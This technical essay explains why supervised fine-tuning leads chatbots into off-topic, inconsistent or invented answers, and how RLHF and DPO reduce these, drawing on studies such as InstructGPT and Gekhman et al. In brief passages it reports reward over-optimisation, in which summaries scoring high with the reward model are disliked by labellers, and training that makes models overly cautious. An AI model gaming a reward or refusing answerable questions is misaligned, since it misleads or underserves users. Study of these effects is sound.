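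Hong and colleagues say that the SFT loss contains no direct penalty for tokens other than the demonstration's, but raising the probability of the demonstration's token lowers the others indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one. Ren shows that training pushes each token's score with a strength equal to the difference between the token's current probability and its target, which is 1 for the demonstration's token and 0 for every other. If the demonstration's token, "blasted", has a probability of 0.6, "took" 0.3 and "museum" 0.1, training pushes "blasted" up with a strength of 0.4, "took" down with 0.3 and "museum" down with 0.1. SFT therefore pushes down the good alternative, "took", three times as hard as the bad one, "museum", because "took" was more probable.

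In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) gives more weight to an argument from learning theory than to the related complaint that SFT penalises good answers for differing from the demonstrator's wording. Goldberg doesn't find that complaint convincing, because SFT works well in practice. The argument from learning theory is that a careless teacher who only gives examples can leave a learner with the wrong rule by omitting the examples that would correct it. If every demonstration about space happens to mention the Apollo program, a model may learn to bring up Apollo when the user asks about Mars. A learner that can try an answer and find out it is wrong doesn't depend so heavily on the teacher's choice of examples.

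Ren's experiments suggest that the curves in *ORPO* may show only an early phase of training. Ren fine-tuned models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters in several passes over 5,000 preferred answers from HH-RLHF or another set of comparisons. For 500 of the prompts, Ren tracked the probability of 14 kinds of response. The probability of other reasonable answers, including reworded demonstrations, rose at first and later fell.

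Ren explains this as the result of two opposing effects. Learning a demonstration makes similar answers more probable, but it also takes probability away from everything other than the demonstration. The first effect is stronger early on, but it fades as the model approaches certainty about the demonstration, and the second then outweighs it. Text with its words in random order is too different from the demonstration for the first effect to raise its probability, so it became less probable from the start. SFT can therefore teach a model to avoid gibberish without training it on any.

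### Answers that leak between questions

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, suggest that SFT may lead to one kind of off-topic answer, in which the model answers one question with phrases or facts from the demonstration for another.

They identify three factors that determine how a single training step on one example changes the model's predictions for another. The first is how far the model's prediction for the first example was from the demonstration. The second is how similar the two examples are to the model, measured by whether they call for similar changes to its parameters. The third is how the model currently spreads its probability over the possible outputs for the second example. In a model that reads handwritten digits, for instance, training on a picture of a 4 also makes the model more likely to read a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike.

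In one of their test prompts, the user asks how to cheat at poker, and the demonstrated response is a question about what the user means by cheating. A demonstration for a different prompt is about next month's game releases. The table shows how the probability of several responses to the poker question changes during SFT.

| Response to the poker question | Probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| Its own demonstration | Rises throughout |
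| A rewording of that demonstration | Rises, then falls |
| A demonstration for another prompt | Rises throughout |
| Its own demonstration with the words scrambled | Falls |

Each time the model trains on the reply about game releases with its own prompt, the probability of that reply rises, and it also rises somewhat for the poker question. Training on the poker demonstration lowers that second probability, but not by enough to cancel the increase. A rewording isn't paired with any prompt in the training data, so it gets no repeated, direct increase.

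Ren and Sutherland call this explanation hypothetical. The reply about game releases could become a thousand times more probable and still never appear, so a rise in probability doesn't show that the model actually gives off-topic answers. The Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Dolly, described earlier, is better evidence that leaks reach the output, because researchers traced its errors to demonstrations about similar concepts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also describes earlier work in which, after a model learned new facts, the names in them became markedly more probable, even in irrelevant contexts.

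Ren and Sutherland also found that two texts from the same language model can count as very similar in their calculations even if the texts are about unrelated subjects. This could make leaks more common in chatbots that learn from another model's answers, although they did not test that.

The difficulty with this explanation is that the same carry-over makes SFT useful. A model can answer a question missing from its demonstrations only because training on some questions changes its answers to others. The roughly 30 examples that stopped early versions of ChatGPT from claiming to send emails also corrected claims about other abilities. Developers therefore can't remove carry-over altogether. Preference training involves it too, since making a preferred answer to one prompt more likely can affect the answers to others.

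Preference training can also create a new problem. When DPO lowers the probability of a rejected answer that was already very improbable, it can also lower the probability of nearly every other answer, including the preferred one. The lost probability goes to whichever answer was already the most likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the desired answers less probable.

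### Demonstrations of facts the model lacks

Goldberg's main argument is about made-up facts and comes from a talk Schulman gave at Berkeley in 2023. It applies to questions a model has to answer from memory, such as what commonly causes flu, not to summarising a supplied text or writing a story.

Suppose a demonstration answers a factual question correctly. If the model learned the fact in pretraining, SFT teaches it to use what it has learned. If it didn't, the model may memorise this answer, which does little harm. But it may instead learn a general habit of producing a plausible answer whether or not it has the information. In Goldberg's words, "supervised training teaches the model to lie". Developers can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

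Goldberg argues that reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem, because invented answers are usually wrong and will get low scores in the long run. Getting the model to say "I don't know" is harder. If it never gives that answer, training has nothing to reward, so Goldberg suggests starting with some demonstrations of it. A correct answer would then need to score well above "I don't know", which would need to score well above a wrong answer. Even so, the model might learn to say "I don't know" too often.

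The argument also applies to chatbots trained on a stronger chatbot's answers. The stronger model may have learned facts that the weaker one hasn't, so copying its answers would encourage guessing. Copying its "I don't know" responses could teach the weaker model to decline questions it could have answered.

This matters for inconsistency because guesses vary. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) give the example "Where is Benedict located?" The right answer is Hubbard County, but the model they tested variously answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

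One reader of Goldberg's essay objected that, in OpenAI's ratings, the SFT version of InstructGPT hallucinated less than the RLHF version. However, those ratings concern information missing from a supplied text, a case Goldberg's argument excludes. Another reader questioned whether the argument holds when fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters, since the model might then learn the new facts properly, as it does in pretraining.

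Gekhman and colleagues tested the argument directly on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They first estimated which facts the base model had already learned, by asking it each question after ten different sets of four example questions and answers. They sorted the facts into four groups:

- It always answered correctly when picking the most probable tokens.
- It sometimes answered correctly that way.
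- It answered correctly only when some randomness was added.
- It never answered correctly.

They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of these facts, keeping the total number of examples the same. The test questions were about other facts, so the model couldn't answer them by memorising the training data. The table shows the model's accuracy after training on each group alone. The first result is from stopping training when the model did best on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data. The second is from training for 50 passes.

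| Base model's answers on the training facts | All test questions, best point (%) | All test questions, 50 passes (%) | Facts it always got right before, best point (%) | Facts it always got right before, 50 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes correct | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Correct only with randomness | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
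| Never correct | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The bottom row supports Schulman and Goldberg. After 50 passes through unfamiliar facts, the model got 44% of the questions in the last column wrong, though it had answered all of them reliably before fine-tuning. The damage also spread across types of question. For example, learning unfamiliar answers about where places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

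Gekhman and colleagues also tracked the mixtures as training went on, counting an example as learned once the model answered it correctly. They found that a simple formula predicted test accuracy well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples familiar and learned) − 8.3 × (share of examples unfamiliar and learned)

Learning an unfamiliar fact therefore hurt about as much as learning a familiar one helped. But the model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly, so at the best stopping point it had learned most of the familiar facts and few of the unfamiliar ones, and removing the unfamiliar facts from the data barely changed accuracy. The slow learning also suggests that fine-tuning isn't simply a continuation of pretraining, as the second reader had hoped.

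The harm thus depends on training for long enough to memorise the unfamiliar facts. Meta trained Llama 2-Chat for two passes, far fewer than 50, so chatbots with similar training may avoid most of this harm. The number of passes is only a rough guide, because the two projects used very different data. Gekhman and colleagues also caution that the best stopping point may differ between tasks, in which case a chatbot that learns many tasks at once could be trained past it on some of them.

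They also found a supervised remedy. In a training mixture of half familiar and half unfamiliar questions, they replaced the answers to the unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. A model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 43.0% right. Relabelling cut wrong answers from 57% of all questions to about 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%, which is the excessive caution Goldberg worried about. After 50 passes, the relabelled model was still right on 61.8% of the questions it chose to answer, while the other model's accuracy had dropped to 38.8%.

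Goldberg argued that developers must use reinforcement learning because they can't tell what a model knows. Gekhman and colleagues' sampling method gives at least a rough way to find out, although it took about 170 runs of the model per question. It also relies on short answers that software can check against a reference, and the researchers did not test it on the longer answers that chatbots usually give.

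Other studies broadly agree that unfamiliar facts cause problems. Gekhman and colleagues cite Ghosal and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on well-known facts were more accurate than models fine-tuned on obscure ones. They also cite Kang and colleagues, who found that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers it learned for unfamiliar questions in training. This would explain why relabelling works, because a model trained on "I don't know" instead of confident inventions would learn to give that answer to other unfamiliar questions. Meta later used the same idea for Llama 3, choosing fine-tuning examples that matched what the model had learned in pretraining.

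Most of this work uses short factual questions and mixes several kinds of knowledge in the training data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* criticises earlier studies for both, and separates the kinds of knowledge to see how each affects different tasks. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only one model and left out the other tasks that a chatbot's demonstrations normally include, so the size of the effect in an ordinary chatbot is uncertain.

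## How comparisons between answers are meant to remove them

For the example SFT model that goes off-topic in 3% of its replies, comparisons supply the missing information about which answers are bad. RLHF and DPO can both start by sampling several answers from the SFT model and having people rank them, but they use the rankings differently.

### Fitting a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine sampled answers per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs each time, for about 33,000 prompts. Most of the answers came from SFT models.

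If 3% of answers are off-topic, a set of four has an 11% chance (1 − 0.97⁴) of including at least one, and a set of nine has a 24% chance. Across 33,000 prompts, contractors would see an off-topic answer alongside better ones in roughly 3,800 to 7,900 sets, which provides plenty of examples to learn from.

OpenAI built the reward model from the SFT model by replacing its last layer, so that it outputs a single score and not probabilities for the next token. To fit the scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

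P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. For a comparison in which people preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores the preferred answer 2 points below. When judges disagree, the average loss is lowest where the predicted probability that each answer is preferred matches the share of judges who chose it. If judges choose the on-topic answer 88% of the time, training moves its score towards 2 points above the other answer's.

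The 88% figure allows for noise in human judgements, even when the choice is between an explanation of the moon landing and one of how bees make honey. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Two judges who each independently chose the on-topic answer 88% of the time would agree 79% of the time. Since many of the contractors' comparisons must have been between two on-topic answers, 88% is probably a cautious estimate for obvious cases. The reward model adds further errors. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors whose rankings they were trained on, and 69.6% of other contractors' choices.

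### Training the chatbot against the reward

In RLHF, the chatbot writes answers to new prompts, and training tries to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the chatbot's probability of giving answer y, π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Averaged over the chatbot's own answers, the logarithm of their ratio, π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), is the reverse KL divergence, with the reference model in place of the demonstrators. The penalty is therefore small if the chatbot stops giving off-topic answers altogether.

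Suppose on-topic answers score 2, off-topic ones score 0, and 3% of the SFT model's answers are off-topic, so its average score is 1.94. PPO changes the probability of each sampled answer according to how much better or worse it scored than expected. The difference is +0.06 for an on-topic answer and −1.94 for an off-topic one. A single off-topic sample therefore has a large effect, although PPO's limit on each update spreads the change over many steps.

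The best possible chatbot under this objective has a simple formula:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to the reference model's probability for that answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so these products still have to be rescaled to sum to one.

With a gap of 2 and β = 0.5, the probability of each on-topic answer relative to an off-topic one is multiplied by e⁴, or about 55. The odds of staying on topic rise from 97:3 to about 5,300:3, so about 0.06% of replies are off topic. The chance of at least one off-topic reply in a 20-turn conversation falls from 46% to about 1%, again assuming replies are independent.

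This calculation assumes that the gap is 2 for every prompt. If the reward model gave on-topic and off-topic answers the same score on a tenth of prompts, the chatbot would still go off-topic 3% of the time on those. The overall rate would be 0.35%, and the chance of at least one off-topic answer in 20 turns would be about 7%. If the reward model scored the off-topic answer 2 points higher on some kind of prompt, the optimal chatbot would go off-topic 63% of the time on that kind of prompt.

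The formula also assumes that training reaches the optimum. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) say in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the formula predicts one off-topic reply in 16 billion, yet InstructGPT still sometimes failed to follow instructions. One reason to expect training to fall short of the optimum is that PPO rarely has an off-topic answer to penalise when the rate is 0.06%, or about one in 1,800.

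### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the DPO loss from this optimum. They rearranged the formula for π* to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the total that rescales the probabilities for prompt x. It is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the chatbot in training, π, in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

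loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Before training, the chatbot and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. With all on-topic answers treated as one answer, the 3% example shows that the two methods agree. At the optimum, the on-topic probability has risen from 0.97 to 0.9994, a log ratio of 0.03. The off-topic probability has fallen from 0.03 to 0.0006, a log ratio of −3.97. The difference between the log ratios is 4, and multiplying it by β gives 2, the gap that the reward model would have learned.

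Each DPO step gives the most weight to pairs that the chatbot currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

### Which causes the method addresses

The SFT loss adds up a separate term for each token, while a judge reads the whole answer. A judge can reject an answer about the Moon landing that spends three paragraphs on how engineers built the Saturn V and never reaches the landing, even if no single token looks wrong. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe the token-by-token loss as an indirect proxy for qualities like coherence, but add that SFT can still teach those qualities if the demonstrations show them often enough.

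Training on rejected answers discourages a model from copying bad demonstrations and adds a separate penalty for bad answers. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the copying problem with a misconception that half of people believe. A model should be able to describe the misconception, but it shouldn't repeat it as fact in half its answers. Comparisons let developers make that answer less likely without removing what the model has learned about the misconception. Comparisons can also penalize an answer carried over from another question's demonstration, if one appears among the samples.

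It is less clear how much the bad examples contribute. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt by quality, then ran DPO on different pairings. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The win rates are statistically corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. The SFT model scored 12.7%.

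| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Win rate after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9 |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8 |

When Pan and colleagues measured general quality, making the preferred answer worse lowered the score by up to 10.7 points, while making the rejected answer better lowered it by 2.9. Much of DPO's benefit in these tests seems to come from good examples, which SFT can also use. However, bad examples may matter more for reducing off-topic output.

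Training on the chatbot's own text addresses errors that build up. If the chatbot drifts into the chemistry of rocket fuel while answering the moon prompt, some samples will return to the astronauts and others won't. The reward model can give higher scores to those that return, so the chatbot learns to recover from a mistake that the demonstrations didn't contain.

### Judging an answer without being able to write it

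Comparing two answers is easier than writing a demonstration, because a person only has to judge existing text instead of coming up with a good answer from scratch. In *Preference Data*, Lambert calls this relative ease one of the core intuitions for why comparisons work so well. Lambert's *Lecture 8* uses the example of two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish. A person can choose a favourite even if they couldn't have written either poem.

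Comparing answers is particularly well suited to off-topic output. A judge who knows nothing about the Apollo program can see that an answer about beekeeping doesn't explain the moon landing. Spotting a contradiction within a reply takes careful reading, but often no expertise.

Lambert points out that the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternatives, so a model can learn from a comparison even when every answer is wrong. This helps on difficult prompts, where developers may struggle to find anyone who can write a demonstration.

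For factual questions, judging an answer is often no easier than giving one. A judge choosing between "Buzz Aldrin" and "Michael Collins" as the second person on the moon has to know the answer or look it up.

### Failures the correction cannot reach

Contractors can reject only the faults that appear in the answers they compare. Suppose a chatbot switches to an unrelated recipe in one reply out of a million. Contractors who compare nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts would probably never see one of these replies. But a service that writes ten million replies a day would produce about ten of them daily.

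Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged if that answer could never appear in the comparisons. This can be exactly true only if training on one answer doesn't change the probability of others. Ren and Sutherland found that it does change them in real models, so rejecting one irrelevant recipe may make others less likely. A reward model can also score kinds of answers that it never saw in its own training, but PPO can use those scores only if the chatbot writes such answers during PPO training.

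The reverse problem arises when good answers are rare. If the SFT model misreads some kind of prompt 99% of the time, a gap of 2 and β = 0.5 would raise its on-topic rate from 1% to only 36%. *P²-DPO* (2026) describes the extreme case, where DPO cannot teach a response that the reference model would never generate.

Judges also miss some failures. Lambert lists several known biases, including a preference for longer answers, flattery, and answers that open well. A reply that explains the landing properly and then invents the user's next message could benefit from that last bias. If judges don't notice a failure at all, its reward gap is zero and the optimum leaves its rate unchanged.

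Inconsistency is harder to correct because it involves several answers, and a comparison only asks which answer to one prompt is better. Take the chatbot that says two astronauts walked on the moon during Apollo 11 in 70% of samples and three in the other 30%. With the same gap and β as before, the effect depends on what the judges know:

| Judges' preference | "Two" at the optimum (%) | "Three" at the optimum (%) |
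|---|---|---|
| "Two", by a gap of 2 | 99 | 1 |
| None, because they don't know | 70 | 30 |
| "Three", by a gap of 2 | 4 | 96 |

The chatbot becomes more consistent in the first and third cases only because the judges favoured one answer, and in the third that answer is wrong. The loss also does not connect different wordings of a question. If judges favoured "Aldrin" under one wording and "Collins" under another, training would make the chatbot contradict itself more often.

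Comparisons can partly address contradictions between turns, because the prompt can include the earlier conversation and a careful judge can check the new reply against it. But during InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, the chatbot wrote one reply, received a score and moved on to another prompt, so training didn't reward it for avoiding problems several turns later. Lambert says that developers normally collect comparisons only on the final reply. If they collect them on every reply, the conversation usually continues from the preferred one. The chatbot then gets little practice at recovering from its own bad replies, so errors can build up across turns as they do across tokens.

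### Fresh answers or fixed pairs

PPO and DPO have the same optimum in theory, but PPO learns from answers the model generates during training, while standard DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, ideally sampled from the SFT model. When developers reuse public pairs and don't have the SFT model that generated them, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers to bring it closer to the data.

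Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2025) separated the effect of the data from that of the algorithm by running DPO with both fixed and fresh answers. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used a reward model to pick the best and worst of several answers to each prompt. They also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. In separate runs on maths problems, a program checked the answers, so those results don't depend on a reward model or an AI judge.

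| Training | AlpacaEval win rate, GPT-4 judge (%) | AlpacaEval win rate, GPT-4o judge (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 47.4 |
| DPO, answers from the starting model | 53.2 | 39.4 | 53.7 |
| DPO, answering model updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| DPO, answering model updated every step | 83.1 | 62.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 58.1 |

DPO with fresh answers did at least as well as GRPO, so the age of the answers mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Updating the answering model every ten steps was nearly as good as updating it every step. The size of the benefit is less certain, since the gain from DPO on the starting model's answers was 26 points with one AI judge and 7 with the other. The starting model had already been through preference training, and these scores don't measure whether off-topic replies became rarer.

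Kim and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. If the starting model seldom writes the best answers, few of its pairs carry any information about them. After one round of training it writes them more often, so the next round's pairs are more informative. Let C measure how poorly the starting model's samples cover the answers that training should favour, R limit how far the target is from the starting model, and ε be the acceptable error. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the number of comparisons needed is

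fixed pairs: C / ε²

fresh pairs: the larger of C × log(R / ε) and R² / ε²

In the worst-case example, C grows like e^R. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, fixed pairs would require about 2.2 million comparisons and fresh pairs about 100,000. The proof assumes a simplified model and that judges follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so these figures only illustrate how large the difference could be.

However, training on a model's own fresh answers is not always better. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with one round of DPO, using either fixed answers from a public dataset or each model's own answers. The same automatic judge labelled both sets. The comparison uses AlpacaEval win rates.

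| Model | Before DPO (%) | After DPO on fixed answers (%) | After DPO on its own answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, SFT only | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama 3 had already received preference training, whereas Zephyr is closer to the SFT-only chatbot in the 3% example. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from a first round on the fixed answers as from one on its own. After that round on fixed answers, a second round on Zephyr's own answers raised its win rate to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for another round on fixed answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that models need varied answers first and good ones later.

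*P²-DPO* claims that DPO's learning signal vanishes on answers far from anything the reference model would write. Zephyr's first round also qualifies this claim, since answers from other models can evidently be close enough for a weak SFT model to learn a good deal from them.

Developers can also combine the two sources. Pan and colleagues mixed rejected answers from the chatbot itself into a fixed set of pairs. When the preferred answers were good, a 10% share of the chatbot's own answers raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. When the preferred answers were poor, the same share raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Increasing the share to 20% did not improve the win rate further in either case.

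## The first before-and-after evidence, from summarisation models and InstructGPT

In theory, training on comparisons should make off-topic answers much rarer. OpenAI's researchers ran some of the earliest detailed tests of this, first on models that summarised Reddit posts and then on InstructGPT. In both projects, people rated the output of SFT and RLHF models on several qualities, which gives more information than a win rate alone.

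### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fine-tuned language models on the short summaries that Reddit users write of their own posts. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on them, and ran PPO. PPO started from the supervised baseline, so the results show the same model before and after preference training.

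Paid labellers compared each model's summaries with the ones the Reddit users had written. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage of the post's important points, and overall quality. The RLHF models scored higher than the supervised models on all four, especially coverage.

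In one post, a user asks for tips for a first-ever date, which will involve cycling to the beach. The supervised model's summary mentions the beach and the question of what to bring, but omits that this is the user's first date, which the RLHF model's summary includes. The supervised summary is on topic but misses some of the point, so the improvement in coverage is some evidence that RLHF reduces the milder kind of off-topic output. It provides little evidence about answers on unrelated subjects, which are less likely when the model has a post to summarise.

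The overall ratings also fit the argument that SFT models reproduce the quality of their training data. Labellers gave the top score to 23% of the summaries written by Reddit users, 20% of those from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, and 45% of those from the RLHF model of the same size.

Part of this improvement came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, which can cover more. Length explains about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

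Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when PPO optimises the reward too hard. Using an earlier reward model, they trained several summarisation models with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and labellers compared the models' summaries with the Reddit users' own. As the penalty weakened, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until labellers tended to dislike the ones the reward model scored highly.

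The comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Stiennon and colleagues say the expense kept them from collecting an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so their results don't show whether spending the same effort on writing good summaries would have worked as well.

### How OpenAI trained and tested InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to the much wider range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. They trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The same contractors, hired by OpenAI after a screening test, wrote the demonstrations, ranked answers for the reward model and did most of the final ratings.

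| Stage | Training prompts | Share from customers (%) | What the contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11 | A demonstration |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 80 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 100 | Nothing |

The contractors wrote the rest of the prompts. The main test used prompts from customers whose requests were not in the training data, so the later stages included much more training than SFT on the kind of prompt in the test. Some of InstructGPT's advantage could come from that rather than from the comparisons. Training the largest model with PPO also took about 12 times as much computation as SFT.

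The SFT model in the published results is different from the one PPO started from. Ouyang and colleagues trained the baseline on the demonstrations for 16 passes and picked the version with the best reward-model score, so preference comparisons slightly influenced even the "SFT-only" model. PPO started from a model trained on the demonstrations for only two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in. The results therefore compare two good recipes and don't strictly measure how one model changed.

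Ouyang and colleagues also trained two kinds of RLHF model. The first kind, trained with plain PPO, got worse at some standard tests, including SQuADv2, in which a model either answers a question from a passage or says that the answer isn't there. The 175-billion-parameter SFT model scored 57.7 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers, and the PPO model scored 43.7. The second kind, PPO-ptx, continued to learn from pretraining text during PPO and scored 59.9. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a KL penalty 100 times stronger than usual with the smallest model, but this did not restore the lost performance. In their results, "InstructGPT" means PPO-ptx unless they say otherwise.

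OpenAI noted that it had trained the InstructGPT models available to customers on the same human feedback, but with a "similar but slightly different" method. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this method was apparently not RLHF. Users' experiences with those models are therefore poor evidence about the effects of RLHF.

### Win rates against the SFT model

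Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. When GPT-3's prompt included text designed to make it follow instructions, the figure fell to 71%. InstructGPT also won 73% of comparisons with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, a result more relevant to the effect of preference training.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough way to divide up the improvement. InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a score gap of 1.7, and its 73% win rate over the SFT baseline corresponds to a gap of 1.0. By this measure, about 60% of the improvement over GPT-3 came from the step from the SFT baseline to InstructGPT.

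However, the choice of demonstrations mattered about as much as preference training. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two public collections of standard language tasks such as classification and question answering. These models won only 30% and 27% of comparisons with the SFT model, which had learned from about 13,000 more suitable demonstrations. The SFT model beat them by about the same margin as InstructGPT beat the SFT model.

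### Attempting the right task

Contractors also answered a series of yes-or-no questions about each answer. Four of them are relevant here:

- Does it fail to follow the correct instruction or task?
- Does it satisfy the constraints in the instruction, such as a limit of two paragraphs?
- Does it contain a hallucination?
- Is it inappropriate for a customer assistant?

The first question comes closest to measuring off-topic output. Answering it still required some guesswork, because the contractors had not written the prompts and could not ask the customers what they meant. The intent was unclear in about 8% of the test prompts.

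Ouyang and colleagues published the results for the first two questions as bar charts without exact figures. They say the PPO models were better than GPT-3 at attempting the correct instruction and following constraints, but they do not compare the PPO models with SFT in their discussion. A commenter on Goldberg's essay about reinforcement learning, "tomatopuree", looked at the charts for each model size and reported that InstructGPT did better than SFT on both. This is the project's most direct evidence that preference training reduces off-topic output, but the size of the reduction is hard to judge without exact figures.

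For the other two questions, OpenAI gave exact figures in its summary of the research:

| Rating | GPT-3 (%) | SFT (%) | InstructGPT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1 | 88.0 | 90.2 |
| Contains a hallucination | 41.4 | 7.8 | 17.2 |

SFT accounts for 6.9 of the 9.1 points by which appropriateness improved, and the step to InstructGPT accounts for the other 2.2. That step reduced inappropriate answers by about a fifth, from 12.0% to 9.8%. An answer can also be inappropriate for reasons unrelated to its subject, such as rudeness, so this measure is only loosely connected to staying on topic. The reduction is still much smaller than one might expect from a 73% win rate. Contractors often preferred InstructGPT's answers even when both were acceptable.

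InstructGPT still sometimes mixed irrelevant text into its answers. One prompt asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. GPT-3 continued the recipe with a baking time instead of writing a list. InstructGPT wrote a list, but it put the baking time at the top, listed cheese twice, and included chopped zucchini pulp as if it were a separate purchase. Ouyang and colleagues also found that the model struggled with instructions that had several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

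Contractors judged each answer separately and ranked answers by quality, but did not check whether a model's answers to the same question agreed, so none of these ratings measures inconsistency.

### Why InstructGPT hallucinated more than the SFT model

Hallucination was an exception to the general trend. SFT cut the rate from 41% to 8%, but it rose again to 17% for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues report InstructGPT's rate as 21% in the paper, and the reason for the difference is unclear. By either figure, InstructGPT hallucinated at least twice as often as the SFT model.

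These ratings apply only to tasks with a supplied text, which made up about 12% of the test prompts. In one example, the prompt contained a news report saying that the pace of American job gains had slowed. The contractors' instructions were to give one positive and one negative trend. InstructGPT's positive trend was that recent job gains had been greater than in earlier months. The demonstration for the same prompt correctly cited the fall in unemployment but misstated the previous week's jobless claims as 860,000 instead of 866,000.

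The reader "eminorhan" based the objection to Goldberg's essay mentioned earlier on these figures, pointing to the paper's bar chart of hallucination rates and calling the arguments against SFT "very handwavy and unconvincing". Another reader, "KastanDay", thought this was an excellent point and suspected that people had misunderstood the original argument.

Tomatopuree replied that the chart was misleading because it combined the three model sizes. According to tomatopuree, the separate results showed a lower hallucination rate for SFT than for InstructGPT only at 175 billion parameters, and that difference was smaller than InstructGPT's lead on the other three ratings.

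That reply is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures. The gap in hallucination is 9.4 points, more than four times the 2.2-point gap in appropriateness. If the figures are averages over three model sizes, with equal numbers of ratings, and SFT did better only at the largest size, the gap at that size must have been at least 28 points. The figures may instead cover only the 175-billion-parameter models, since OpenAI's toxicity scores, which carry the same description, are identical to the paper's scores for those models. In that case, the gap for the largest models is 9.4 points, which is still not small.

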